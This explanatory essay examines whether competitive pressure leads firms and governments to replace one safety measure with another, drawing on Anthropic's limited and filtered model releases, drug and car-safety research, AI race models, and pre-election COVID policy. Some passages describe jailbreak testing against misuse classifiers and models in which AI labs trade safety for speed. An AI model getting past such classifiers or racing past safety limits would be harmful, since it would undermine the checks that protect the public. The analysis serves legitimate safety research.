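# Whether Firms Under Competitive Pressure Replace One Safety Measure With Another, and Whether Outcomes Improve

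## What counts as replacing one safety measure with another

A company with a dangerous product can guard against misuse by selling only to buyers it has vetted, or by selling to everybody and building in a filter that blocks the dangerous uses. The filter brings in more customers, so a company with rivals has a commercial reason to prefer it. Firms in aviation, banking, nursing care and car making face similar choices. Politicians do too, because they can lose an election over a protective measure that voters dislike. The questions are whether the pressure makes firms and politicians switch to the cheaper or more popular measure, and whether people are safer afterwards.

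In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic took both courses with closely related models. In April it released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure. In June it put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale. Fable 5 comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for misuse. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing system, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Vetted partners got the same underlying model as Fable 5 without the cyber filters, under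 the name Claude Mythos 5.

Anthropic replaced a limit on access with a filter for the general public. For vetted partners, it kept the limit and removed part of the filter. It had said in April that it hoped to offer such capabilities to all its users once it had strong enough safeguards, and by June it judged that it had them. It also wrote that it had wanted to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, and that it accepted overly broad filters in order to do so. Both a patient engineering programme and a race with OpenAI and Google DeepMind would produce this sequence of events. Telling them apart requires firmer definitions and some agreement about what counts as evidence.

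### The terms

Suppose a haulage firm's drivers sometimes fall asleep at the wheel, and the law makes each driver rest for a set number of hours. That rule is a *mandated control*, meaning a safety measure required by a law, a regulator or the firm's own published commitment. The source of the requirement matters because a firm that breaks a statute risks prosecution, whereas a firm that abandons its own promise may face only bad publicity, and can usually rewrite the promise first.

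Suppose the haulage firm fits its cabs with an alarm that sounds when the driver's eyes close. If it uses the alarm in place of the rest hours, the alarm is an *alternative measure*, a different measure aimed at the same harm. *Substitution* means using less of one safety measure because more of another is in use. The firm substitutes if it enforces the rest hours less strictly because it has the alarm. *Competitive pressure* is the loss of customers, revenue, lead or votes that an actor expects if it takes on a safety burden its rivals avoid. The haulage firm, for example, expects to lose contracts to firms whose drivers skip their rest. The expected loss need not be real, because firms act on what they expect, even when they are wrong.

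The rest rule and the alarm are also different kinds of measure. A *deployment restriction* limits who may use a product, or where or when they may use it, as the rest rule limits when a driver may take the lorry out. A *technical mitigation* changes the product, or a system around it, to make each use less dangerous without limiting who may use it. The alarm does this for lorries and the classifiers do it for Fable 5. Some technical mitigations also restrict access in practice. Anthropic set Fable 5 to pass most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, which in practice prevents many biologists from using the stronger one, and the company planned a separate programme to restore access for selected researchers.

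The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code through which AI developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It lists both filtering a model's inputs and outputs and limiting access to vetted users as examples of "safety mitigations". Developers who sign the code promise to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, the remedies include restricting the model's use or withdrawing it from the market, along with adding further mitigations and assessing the model again. For security against theft of the model, a developer may replace a listed measure with an alternative that achieves the same objective, but must justify the alternative in a report to the EU's AI Office.

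*Complements* are safety measures that people use together because each makes the other more worthwhile. *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of research on how organisations combine their practices, credits Milgrom and Roberts with the general idea that doing more of one thing raises the return from doing more of the other. The haulier's alarm complements rest if a driver who hears it is free to pull over and sleep, but it is worth much less if he has to drive on.

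Two safety measures that seem to be substitutes can turn out to be complements. *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice* (Courbage, 2001) starts from Ehrlich and Becker's 1972 result that buying insurance is a substitute for "self-insurance" (spending money to make a loss smaller) but can be a complement to "self-protection" (spending money to make a loss less likely). If an insurer charges careful customers less, the discount is worth more to customers who buy more cover, which gives them more reason to take care. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) reaches a comparable conclusion about safety rules that apply before an accident and lawsuits that follow one. Economists had generally viewed the two as substitutes, but the paper shows that under uncertainty, liability for negligence is inefficient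 on its own and safety rules can correct the inefficiency. A firm's claim that two measures are interchangeable should therefore be checked.

### Changes that resemble substitution

A haulier that cuts drivers' rest hours and puts nothing in their place has dropped a safety measure rather than replaced it, and the only open question is how much protection was lost. Dropping a measure can look like replacing it when the supposed alternative exists only on paper or guards against a different harm, such as a tyre-pressure sensor, which doesn't reduce the risk from a driver falling asleep.

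A haulier that fits the alarm and keeps the rest hours has added a measure, not replaced one. Replacement often begins this way. The firm uses both measures for a year or two, comes to trust the new one, and then relaxes the old one. An observer who looks only in the first year will see extra safety and may miss a replacement that has happened by the third.

A swap is harder to recognise when it happens because somebody has invented a better measure. In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, the legal scholar Wiener (1998) calls the danger that a measure is meant to reduce the "target risk", and any danger that the measure itself increases the "countervailing risk". Early airbags did both. By the federal figures Wiener cites, passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. He and John Graham had earlier drawn a curve, the "risk protection frontier", showing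 the combinations of protection against two risks that a society can achieve if it uses limited resources efficiently. Weakening the airbags moves society along the curve, because the bags kill fewer children but also save fewer adults. A better measure, such as a "smart" airbag that kills fewer children and saves more adults, moves the whole curve outward.

The same curve can describe two measures against a single harm, if one axis is protection and the other is access to the product. Replacing vetting with a filter shifts the curve outward if the filter stops as much misuse and lets in many more legitimate users. If it also lets in more misuse, the firm has only moved along the curve, though it has a strong incentive to describe the change as an outward shift. The European code allows for real improvements. Under its recitals, developers deserve recognition if they can demonstrate that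 they have achieved equal or superior safety by more efficient means.

### Three tests

All seven cases below go through the same three tests, on pressure, on the switch itself and on total harm.

Nearly every firm has rivals, so having them is not enough evidence of pressure. The actor must also have expected to lose something by keeping the original safety measure. An internal memo about a competitor's launch date or a private poll before an election would show this. Without such a document, pressure is still a plausible reason for switching if actors in competitive markets switch more often than similar actors in markets with little competition.

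Replacement also requires evidence that one measure fell *because* the other rose. Showing that both changes happened in the same year is not enough, since a new law, a scandal or a change of management could cause both. A document in which the decision-maker offers one measure in exchange for the other is good evidence. So is a comparison with other decision-makers who had the same reasons to abandon the old measure but could not get the new one. If they kept the old measure, the arrival of the new one probably explains the switch.

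The last test compares *total harm* with what it would have been without the switch, which researchers call the counterfactual. Total harm means all harm of the relevant kind, including harm that has moved to other people, products or places. This test is by far the hardest of the three because nobody can observe the counterfactual directly.

The painkiller OxyContin shows how far a partial count can mislead. The original pill released its dose over twelve hours, and people who misused it crushed it to get the whole dose at once. In 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, introduced a version that is hard to crush or dissolve, which is a technical mitigation as defined above. Self-reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% over the next four years. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, examined what happened to deaths. They compared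 states where misuse of OxyContin had been common with states where it had been rare, because the new pill should have had more effect in the first group. The pill had reached the whole country at once, while states were also trying other policies, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have mixed the effects together.

Before 2010, heroin deaths had followed nearly the same path in high-misuse and low-misuse states, but they diverged in the year after the change. Each percentage-point fall in OxyContin misuse caused by the new pill led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people, while total overdose deaths did not change. Alpert and colleagues found a slight rise in deaths from 2007, and other researchers had objected that heroin use was already rising before 2010, but the earlier rise in deaths does not explain the sharp break that year. The result also held when they left out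 Florida, which was then cracking down on clinics that sold opioids freely. This example involves drug users switching drugs, whereas the seven cases involve firms and governments changing safety measures, but the same counting problem arises in both.

Drug-policy experts call this the balloon effect, in which pressure in one place makes the problem reappear in another, according to an American Economic Association article on the study. Whipple's *Redistributing Risk* gives an example from outside drug policy, the pesticide EDB, whose leading alternatives had been studied less and may have been no safer. People may also take more risks once they feel protected, which is known as offsetting behaviour. Wiener attributes part of the neglect of such effects to specialisation. A single decision-maker who felt all the consequences could weigh one risk against another, but an agency with a narrow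 remit has little reason to consider effects outside it.

Harm that a safety measure shifts elsewhere is also easy to overcount. Critics of toxic waste clean-ups have objected that the workers risk injury. As Wiener points out, only the risk beyond what those workers would have faced in another job should count.

A second difficulty is that a measured indicator can improve without any reduction in harm. OxyContin misuse did fall, and anyone who tracked only that would have called the new pill a success. The published evidence on Fable 5 has the same limitation. Anthropic reported that an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak (a general method for getting past the filters) in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. These results indicate how hard the filters are to beat, but they don't cover the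 attacks that criminals carry out, whether with Fable 5 or with another company's model after Fable 5's filters block them.

When disasters are rare, a few years without one is weak evidence that a new safety measure works as well as the one it replaced. Suppose a disaster happens once in 20 years on average, and switching measures doubles the rate to once in 10. If disasters strike independently and at a constant rate, the chance of five years without one is *e*^(−5/20), or about 78%, under the old measure and *e*^(−5/10), or about 61%, under the new one. Five such years are therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the old measure. Ruling out the doubled rate at the usual 5% level would take about 30 years without a disaster, and few technologies stay the same for that long. Investigators rely instead on near misses, laboratory tests and reconstructions of single accidents, which are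 more useful for explaining how a failure happened than for estimating how often to expect one.

Total harm is hard to assess even with decades of data. Wiener thought it "almost sure" that thirty years of risk regulation had helped more than it had hurt, but conceded that this was hard to test because the data were limited and a different regulatory history was hard to model. A case can therefore meet the tests for competitive pressure and for replacing one measure with another while the test for total harm remains unresolved.

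### The choice of cases

The seven cases are lockdowns and contact tracing before elections in 2020; physical restraints and sedating drugs in nursing homes; capital limits and riskier assets in banks; software and short pilot courses on the Boeing 737 MAX; driver monitoring in Tesla's Autopilot; limited release and misuse filters for advanced AI models; and the policies that AI companies adopted in place of their promises to pause. In each case, either a switch is documented or researchers have looked for one in the data. The cases cover competition for votes as well as revenue, and they include controls based on law, on a regulator's decision, and only on a company's word.

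A selection made this way can show that substitution happens and by what steps, but not how common it is, because it leaves out the firms that faced the same pressure and kept the costly measure. No better count seems to exist. Whipple wrote of risks that regulation merely moves around that "no one knows how prevalent such cases are," and added that many safety measures, perhaps most, work without any conspicuous shift of risk.

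The selection probably also leans towards bad outcomes. A switch that ends in a crash or a bank failure leads to investigations, lawsuits and the release of internal documents, while a switch that works well leaves few records. In the AI cases, by contrast, the switches are recent and the companies announced many of them openly, so the changes are fairly well documented but the record of harm covers only a short period.

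## What models of competition predict

Firms replace safety measures even when they have no rivals, so isolating the effect of competition requires comparing what a firm does when it has rivals with what it would do without them.

### One firm and two measures

Suppose crashes by tired drivers would cost the haulage firm £100,000 a year if it did nothing. Enforcing rest hours costs £20,000 a year and prevents 90% of those crashes. The alarm costs £5,000 and prevents 80% of whatever crashes remain. If the firm pays for all the damage, it will pick the option with the lowest total cost.

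| Option | Safety spending | Crash costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | £0 | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Rest hours only | £20,000 | £10,000 | £30,000 |
| Alarm only | £5,000 | £20,000 | £25,000 |
| Both | £25,000 | £2,000 | £27,000 |

Without the alarm, the firm would enforce rest hours. Once the alarm is available, the firm buys it and stops enforcing them, because rest hours save £90,000 on their own but only £18,000 with the alarm in place, which is less than they cost. The switch lowers the firm's total costs by £5,000 but doubles its crash costs.

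The firm's choice depends on how much crashes would cost it. If they would cost it £200,000 a year with neither measure, using both is the cheapest option, at £29,000. If the firm pays for only half of the damage and its victims bear the rest, its costs are the same as in the table, so it uses the alarm alone. Crashes then cost the firm and its victims a total of £40,000 a year, compared with £4,000 if the firm used both measures.

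Two independent safety measures that each stop 90% of failures together let 1% through, because the second catches nine-tenths of the 10% that get past the first. A single better measure that stops 95% lets 5% through. A firm that replaces the pair with the single measure therefore has five times as many failures, even though it can truthfully claim to use the most effective measure on the market. To match the pair, the single measure would have to stop 99%.

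Much depends on whether the two older measures fail independently. If the same attacks tend to defeat both, the pair is weaker than it would be if they did, and in the worst case it lets 10% of attacks through. The single measure is better when an attack that gets past one of the older measures has more than a 50% chance of getting past the other.

### More users behind a filter

Replacing a limit on access with a filter also changes the number of people who can misuse the product. A simple formula for total harm is

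total harm = *N* × *m* × (1 − *e*),

where *N* is the number of users, *m* is the share of them with harmful intent, and *e* is the share of harmful attempts that the filter stops. Assume for now that each harmful user tries once, succeeds unless the filter intervenes, and does the same damage as any other.

If a company has no filter and 0.1% of its 1,000 users have harmful intent, it can expect one successful misuse. If it then opens the product to 1,000,000 users with the same share of harmful intent and adds a filter that stops a fraction *e* of misuse attempts, it can expect 1,000(1 − *e*) successful misuses. The filter must stop 99.9% of attempts to keep the expected number at one. A filter that stops 99% would let through ten.

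The required figure moves a good deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Expected successes under limited access | Share the filter must stop to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.9% |
| The wide release reaches only 10,000 users | 1 | 90% |
| Vetting cuts harmful intent among the first 1,000 users to 0.01% | 0.1 | 99.99% |
| Each harmful user tries ten times | 1 | 99.99% |
| 1% of the harmful outsiders get in despite the limit | about 11 | 98.9% |

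Vetted customers are less likely than the general public to have harmful intent. If vetting removes nine out of ten people with such intent, the permitted failure rate for a filter that replaces it is ten times lower. Repeated attempts also lower the permitted rate, because a filter that stops 99.9% of single attempts lets roughly 1% of users succeed within ten tries, if each try has an independent chance. Leaks raise the permitted rate, because a limit that outsiders can evade was already giving less protection.

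People whom one company turns away may also go to a competitor. Suppose half of them succeed with the competitor's product, whether the first company's vetting or its filter stopped them. The break-even figure stays at 99.9%, because the competitor's product weakens both protections by the same proportion. But the difference in misuse between restricted and wide release halves. With a 99% filter, wide release adds 4.5 successful misuses to the total, rather than the nine it would add if nobody could turn to a competitor.

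The formula counts only harm and omits any good the additional users do. That good may include preventing the same kind of harm, as when defenders use an AI model to find and repair software flaws.

### How one measure changes the value of another

The haulier's measures are substitutes because each reduces the benefit of the other. Ehrlich and Becker found that insurance can replace one precaution and encourage another. Suppose a homeowner has a 2% chance each year of a fire that would cost her £100,000. Full insurance at a fair price costs £2,000 a year. Sprinklers that halve the damage have much the same effect as insurance, since both leave her with more money if there is a fire and less if there isn't. When insurance becomes cheaper, she has less reason to install sprinklers.

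Safer wiring halves the chance of a fire. If an uninsured owner buys it and the house burns anyway, she loses both the house and the money she spent on wiring. Insurance removes that risk. If her insurer also halves her premium from £2,000 to £1,000 a year, any wiring that costs her less than £1,000 a year pays for itself. But if the insurer cannot observe the wiring and charges everybody £2,000, an insured owner saves nothing by installing it, so insurance becomes a substitute for care.

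The same reasoning applies to vetting and filters. A filter that flags a suspicious account is worth more to a company that knows who owns the account, because the company can then ban that person permanently. Vetting and filters are therefore complements for a company that bans people this way, but closer to substitutes for one that only blocks the flagged request.

Offsetting behaviour can also make a safety measure less effective than it seems. Sam Peltzman, a Chicago economist, argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that drivers in cars with compulsory safety equipment drove so much more dangerously that they cancelled almost all of the benefit. Drivers weigh speed against danger, so a device that makes crashes less deadly gives them a reason to drive faster. Suppose a seat belt cuts a driver's risk of death in a crash by 40%. Drivers would have to crash 67% more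 often to cancel that benefit. If the extra crashes cancelled only half of it, driver deaths would still fall by 20%. The belt doesn't protect pedestrians, so they would face all of the extra risk.

The theory does not predict how large the offset will be. Peltzman estimated it, but a later analysis of his data found numerous errors, and his model failed to predict death rates from before the regulations. Research in other settings has often found some offset, but generally less than half of the direct benefit. When Newfoundland made seat belts compulsory, their use rose from 16% to 77%. Speed, following distance and behaviour at junctions changed by similar amounts there and in Nova Scotia, which had no such law, except that Newfoundland's drivers became slower on expressways. Munich taxis with anti-lock brakes, however, crashed about as often as identical taxis without them. One likely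 reason for the difference is that drivers feel better brakes at every stop but don't notice a seat belt's benefit until they crash.

Even a modest offset can make replacing one measure with another more expensive than keeping both. If the haulier's drivers come to rely on the alarm and lose a quarter of its benefit as a result, it prevents 60% of crashes instead of 80%. In the first table, the alarm alone would then cost £45,000 in total and both measures together £29,000, the lowest total of any option. A firm that trusted the manufacturer's figure of 80% would have dropped the rest hours by mistake.

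### Adding rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A parameter called enmity measures how much a team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 is as happy with a rival's success as with its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

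Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × enmity. The price is an extra risk of disaster of *ε* in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have a probability of 1/*n*. Gain and loss balance when

*s* = *μ* / (*n* × enmity),

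or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. With *μ* = 1 and an enmity of 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. If enmity is only 0.5, two teams choose full safety, while five still run a 60% risk. A single team with no rivals would always choose full safety, because in this model safety costs nothing except position in the race.

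Risk usually rises when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and an enmity of 1, it rises from 50% to 67%, whether each team learns only its own capability or everyone's. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

But adding teams can also reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals. When capability matters much more than safety to the outcome (*μ* = 6, with an enmity of 0.5), Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a risk of about 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

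*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between firms to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same pool of resources, a larger part of it goes to speed, and the probability of catastrophe rises.

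The model has a critical market size, above which firms keep racing even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in an article from her university's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. The cutoff also matters for policy on computing power and other inputs. Extra resources per firm always speed up the race. They can still reduce the danger in a market with few firms, which have room to use some of them for safety, but they increase it in a crowded market.

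Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examined the terms on which a developer trades safety for performance. Their developers buy computing power and divide it between the two. Performance *p* rises with the computing power *X*<sub>p</sub> that a developer spends on it, and safety *s* rises with its own share *X*<sub>s</sub> but may fall as performance improves:

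*p* = *B* *X*<sub>p</sub><sup>*β*</sup>  and  *s* = *A* *X*<sub>s</sub><sup>*α*</sup> *p*<sup>−*θ*</sup>.

The constants *A* and *B* set how productive the spending is, and *α* and *β* set how quickly the returns diminish. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The exponent *θ* measures what AI researchers call the safety tax. When *θ* is high, each gain in performance makes the system much harder to keep safe. *θ* can be low or even negative if customers refuse to buy an unsafe product, which is likely for self-driving cars, according to the paper.

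Doubling both kinds of spending multiplies safety by 2 to the power (*α* − *θβ*). With *α* = *β* = 0.5, safety falls by about 16% if *θ* = 1.5 and rises by about 19% if *θ* = 0.5. More expensive computing power therefore makes identical competitors safer only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. A small subsidy to one developer can reduce safety because it may intensify the race. A very large subsidy lets the recipient pull far enough ahead to be careful.

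Jensen and colleagues leave out performance that depends on where a company allows its product to operate, such as whether a self-driving mode works only on highways or also on city streets. They therefore omit a deployment restriction that a firm might give up in exchange for better technology.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models how two firms decide when to release AI systems that may be unsafe. A firm can release its system at once, after which everyone learns whether it is safe and the firm can withdraw it if it is not. Or the firm can wait and run a beta test, which gives an imperfect signal of safety. An early release wins a larger share of the market, and the firm pays for only part of any harm. The two systems tend to share faults because developers build them by similar methods.

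Competition can lead firms to release too early or too late. If being first is valuable and the systems are alike, both firms may release too early, even though they would earn more together by waiting. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. But if beta tests are poor and a rival's release would reveal almost everything, each firm prefers to let the other take the risk, and too few release. As the probability of an unsafe system rises, the outcome shifts from the race to the bottom to excessive waiting, and then to a range where the danger is so great that neither firm would release early, with or without competition.

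A single firm with no competitor would also choose the wrong date in most cases. Its interests match society's only if it bears the same share of the total harm as it receives of the total benefit. If customers gain £2 for every £1 of profit, for instance, the firm should pay for a third of the harm it causes. Heavier liability would make it too cautious.

A regulator might respond to such problems by setting a *safety floor*, a required minimum level of safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a floor can lower safety when two companies build a product in turn. A general developer makes an AI model and raises its safety to some level. A specialist, such as a company that adapts the model for hospitals, then makes it safer still and sells the result, and the two share the revenue.

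In a hypothetical example without regulation, the developer raises safety to 6 and the specialist raises it to 10. If the developer had stopped at 4, the specialist would have stopped at 8, and the developer would have lost revenue. If a regulator then requires the specialist to reach at least 9, the developer can stop at 4, because the specialist must make up the remaining 5 points. The product reaches the market at 9, one point lower than without the rule.

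Laufer and colleagues prove that this happens for a broad class of cost functions, provided that both companies would have invested in safety and performance without regulation. It happens only if the floor is weak, meaning no higher than the safety level the market would have reached anyway. A floor on the developer alone never backfires. Suitable floors on both companies can raise safety and leave both better off, because each can invest without fear that the other will take advantage.

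### Two measures in the same race

Little in these models bears directly on whether firms replace one safety measure with another. In the models by Armstrong, Jensen, Bueno de Mesquita and their co-authors, each firm chooses only how much safety to provide. In Laufer and colleagues' model, two companies both adjust a single level of safety. Choi and colleagues' model comes closest to having two measures, since a firm that releases early relies on withdrawal after trouble instead of testing beforehand, but the firm still decides only when to release. None of the models allows a firm to drop a limit on access because it has built a filter.

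Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, treats the pace of research and safety effort as separate variables, but laboratories in the model choose only the pace. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three competing laboratories, each spending 5% of its computing power on safety research, get through this period in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common limit on research, set at the level that is best for the three together, lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the risk to 4.1%. If a rule instead makes every laboratory spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the risk falls only to 53.6%.

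The safety rule has so little effect because Gan's model assumes diminishing returns. Half of all safety learning requires no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power given to safety. Raising that share fivefold therefore makes learning only about 1.6 times as fast, whereas the limit on pace gives researchers nearly four times as many months. If safety research benefited more from extra computing power, raising the share would be a better replacement for time. The 75% and 18-month figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents the results as an illustration, not an estimate.

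One further assumption, which Armstrong and colleagues did not make, turns their race into a model of substitution. Suppose every team gets a free filter that costs it no speed and stops a share *f* of the disasters that its own caution would have missed. A disaster now requires both measures to fail, so its probability is (1 − *s*)(1 − *f*). Caution slows a team down as much as before but prevents fewer disasters, so each team chooses less of it. With two teams, *μ* = 1, an enmity of 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, the gain and loss from cutting caution balance when

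1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *f*) = (1 − *f*) / 2.

Without a filter, each team chooses a caution level of 0.5 and the risk is 50%, as before. A filter that stops 20% of disasters reduces caution to 0.25, and the risk rises to 60%. A filter that stops a third of them eliminates caution, and the risk peaks at 67%. Beyond that point, the teams have no caution left to give up, so better filters reduce the risk. It returns to 50% when the filter stops half of all disasters, and falls to 10% when the filter stops nine in ten.

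So a weak alternative measure can leave everyone in a race worse off, even if it is free and works as its makers claim, while a strong one makes everyone safer. In this version of the model, the new measure improves safety if it stops a larger share of disasters than the caution that competition had left in place. With five teams, that caution is only 0.2, so any filter that stops more than 20% of disasters is an improvement. The right comparison for a real switch is therefore with the protection the old measure still gave under pressure, which may be much less than it was supposed to give.

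The result depends on the assumptions that the team that loses the race gets nothing it values and that teams know how effective the filter is. A team that overestimated its filter would give up too much caution, and the filter would then have to be more effective than calculated for anyone to benefit.

### A race with human players

People may not behave as these models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player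 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had moved furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

At the end of the race, a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in it. The probability of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum, which the experimenters set at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups. They preregistered the comparison between 60% and 90%, and added the 10% group after the first results differed from their predictions.

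Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% had no detectable effect on how often players chose Unsafe. From the second round onwards, they chose it 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread among individuals, was −0.03. Players' general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their choices either.

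In the 10% group the Unsafe share was 64.0%, which gives effect sizes of 0.34 against the 60% group and 0.32 against the 90% group, small to moderate by the usual standards. These differences are barely statistically significant, and they disappear when the analysis adjusts for players' backgrounds. The groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69% of the 10% group but 23% of the 60% group.

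The rules may explain why raising the maximum risk had so little effect. Against an opponent who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice in a nine-round game is enough to win. Even in the group with a 90% maximum risk, that choice carries a risk of only 10%. Its expected payoff is about 99 units, compared with 59 if both players always choose Safe and tie. Players therefore had a strong reason to be slightly unsafe at every level of maximum risk.

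The paper's main conclusions come from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The researchers chose these analyses after seeing that their registered predictions had failed. The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after the opponent had chosen it in the previous round, depending on the statistical model.

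The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an Unsafe choice, but this result is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe, players who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that earlier play influences both players' choices, so these associations do not isolate the effect of one move on the next.

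Players in the experiment could be careful or careless, but they had no alternative safety measure, such as a filter they could buy before moving faster. Every player also had exactly one rival, so there was no group under less pressure to compare them with, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. An experiment that tested for substitution would need a third option that reduced the risk without slowing the player down, some participants who played without a rival, and a bystander who lost money when a player had a setback.

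## Governments facing re-election: lockdowns and contact tracing in 2020

In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when vaccines were unavailable to nearly everyone, governments had two main ways to slow the virus. They could close workplaces and order people to stay at home, or they could rely on contact tracing, in which health workers find an infected person's recent contacts and ask only them to isolate. Lockdowns damage the economy within weeks, whereas tracing leaves most people free to work and shop, so a president who expects voters to punish a recession has a reason to prefer tracing. A lockdown is a mandated control, because the law requires it, and tracing is an alternative measure, but a government under pressure can repeal the mandate itself, which a haulage firm cannot do.

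Some governments eased restrictions shortly before elections. According to *Balancing public health and civil liberties in times of pandemic*, Poland's health ministry cancelled most of its rules in the few weeks before the presidential election of 28 June 2020, although infections had not fallen much. But countries without elections were also reopening by June, so the timing does not show that the election was the reason.

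### Separating the election from the epidemic

*Electoral Concerns Reduce Restrictive Measures During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Pulejo and Querubín, 2020) compared 65 countries whose constitutions limit how many terms the head of government may serve. All except Thailand have presidential systems. When the virus arrived, the leaders differed in whether they could run for another term and in how soon the next election was due, which ranged from months to years. Term limits and election dates were set before the outbreak, so neither was a response to it.

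The measure of strictness came from the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, which scores each country daily from 0 (no restrictions) to 100 (the strictest possible). The score averages nine indicators. They cover schools, workplaces, public events, gatherings, public transport, stay-at-home orders, movement within the country, international travel and public information campaigns. Pulejo and Querubín averaged each country's score from its first case to 29 May 2020 and fitted the equation

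*S* = *a* + *bR* + *cP* + *dRP*.

*S* is the average score, and *R* is 1 if the leader may run again and 0 otherwise. *P* is minus the number of years from the first case to the next scheduled election, so it rises towards 0 as the election gets closer.

The most important number is *d*, because *b* and *c* could reflect something other than the wish to win. Leaders who can run again may have less experience, so *b* might reflect inexperience in handling an epidemic. An approaching election also takes up officials' time, so *c* might reflect distraction. But officials have to organise an election whether or not the president is on the ballot. If closeness to an election lowers strictness only where the leader can run, the wish to win is the likelier explanation.

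The estimate of *d* was −5.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −10 to −1. For each year closer to the election, restrictions were about 3.7 points looser among leaders who could run and about 1.7 points stricter among those who could not, though the second trend was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The 5.4 points are the difference between these trends. The average score was 68, and dropping one of the nine measures completely for the whole period would lower a country's score by about 11 points, so the difference is equivalent to about half a measure for each year closer to the election.

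The result held up under many checks. Pulejo and Querubín tested whether the combination of eligibility and closeness was related to 48 other national characteristics, such as income, population density and links with China. It was related to only one, the leader's last winning margin, and chance alone would be expected to produce about two such results in 48 tests at the 5% level. Leaving out any one country made little difference. The result also did not depend on the virus having reached some countries later than others. When countries were compared on the day each reached one case per 100,000 people, the estimated effect was larger, at 8.1 points per year. Even so, the study compares a few dozen very different countries, and the electoral variables explained only 12% to 24% of the variation in strictness, depending on the sample and measure.

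The 5.4-point figure comes from the working paper. Pulejo and Querubín's (2021) journal article of the same title keeps the main finding but limits the claim to presidential systems and the onset of the epidemic. When Méndez Beck interviewed the two economists after publication for the *COVID-19 Governance Series*, they gave the same end date and another of the working paper's estimates, a 17-point gap between countries whose leaders could run for re-election and countries whose leaders could not. This suggests that the main estimates changed little.

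The interview should have qualified the 17-point gap, which is the value of *b* in this equation and applies to a country whose election falls on the day of its first case. The gap is about 6 points when the election is two years away, and it disappears at just over three years. Pulejo and Querubín illustrate the 17 points with Colombia, whose president could not run again, and France, whose president could. Both countries were due to vote about two years later, so the model accounts for only about a third of the difference between them.

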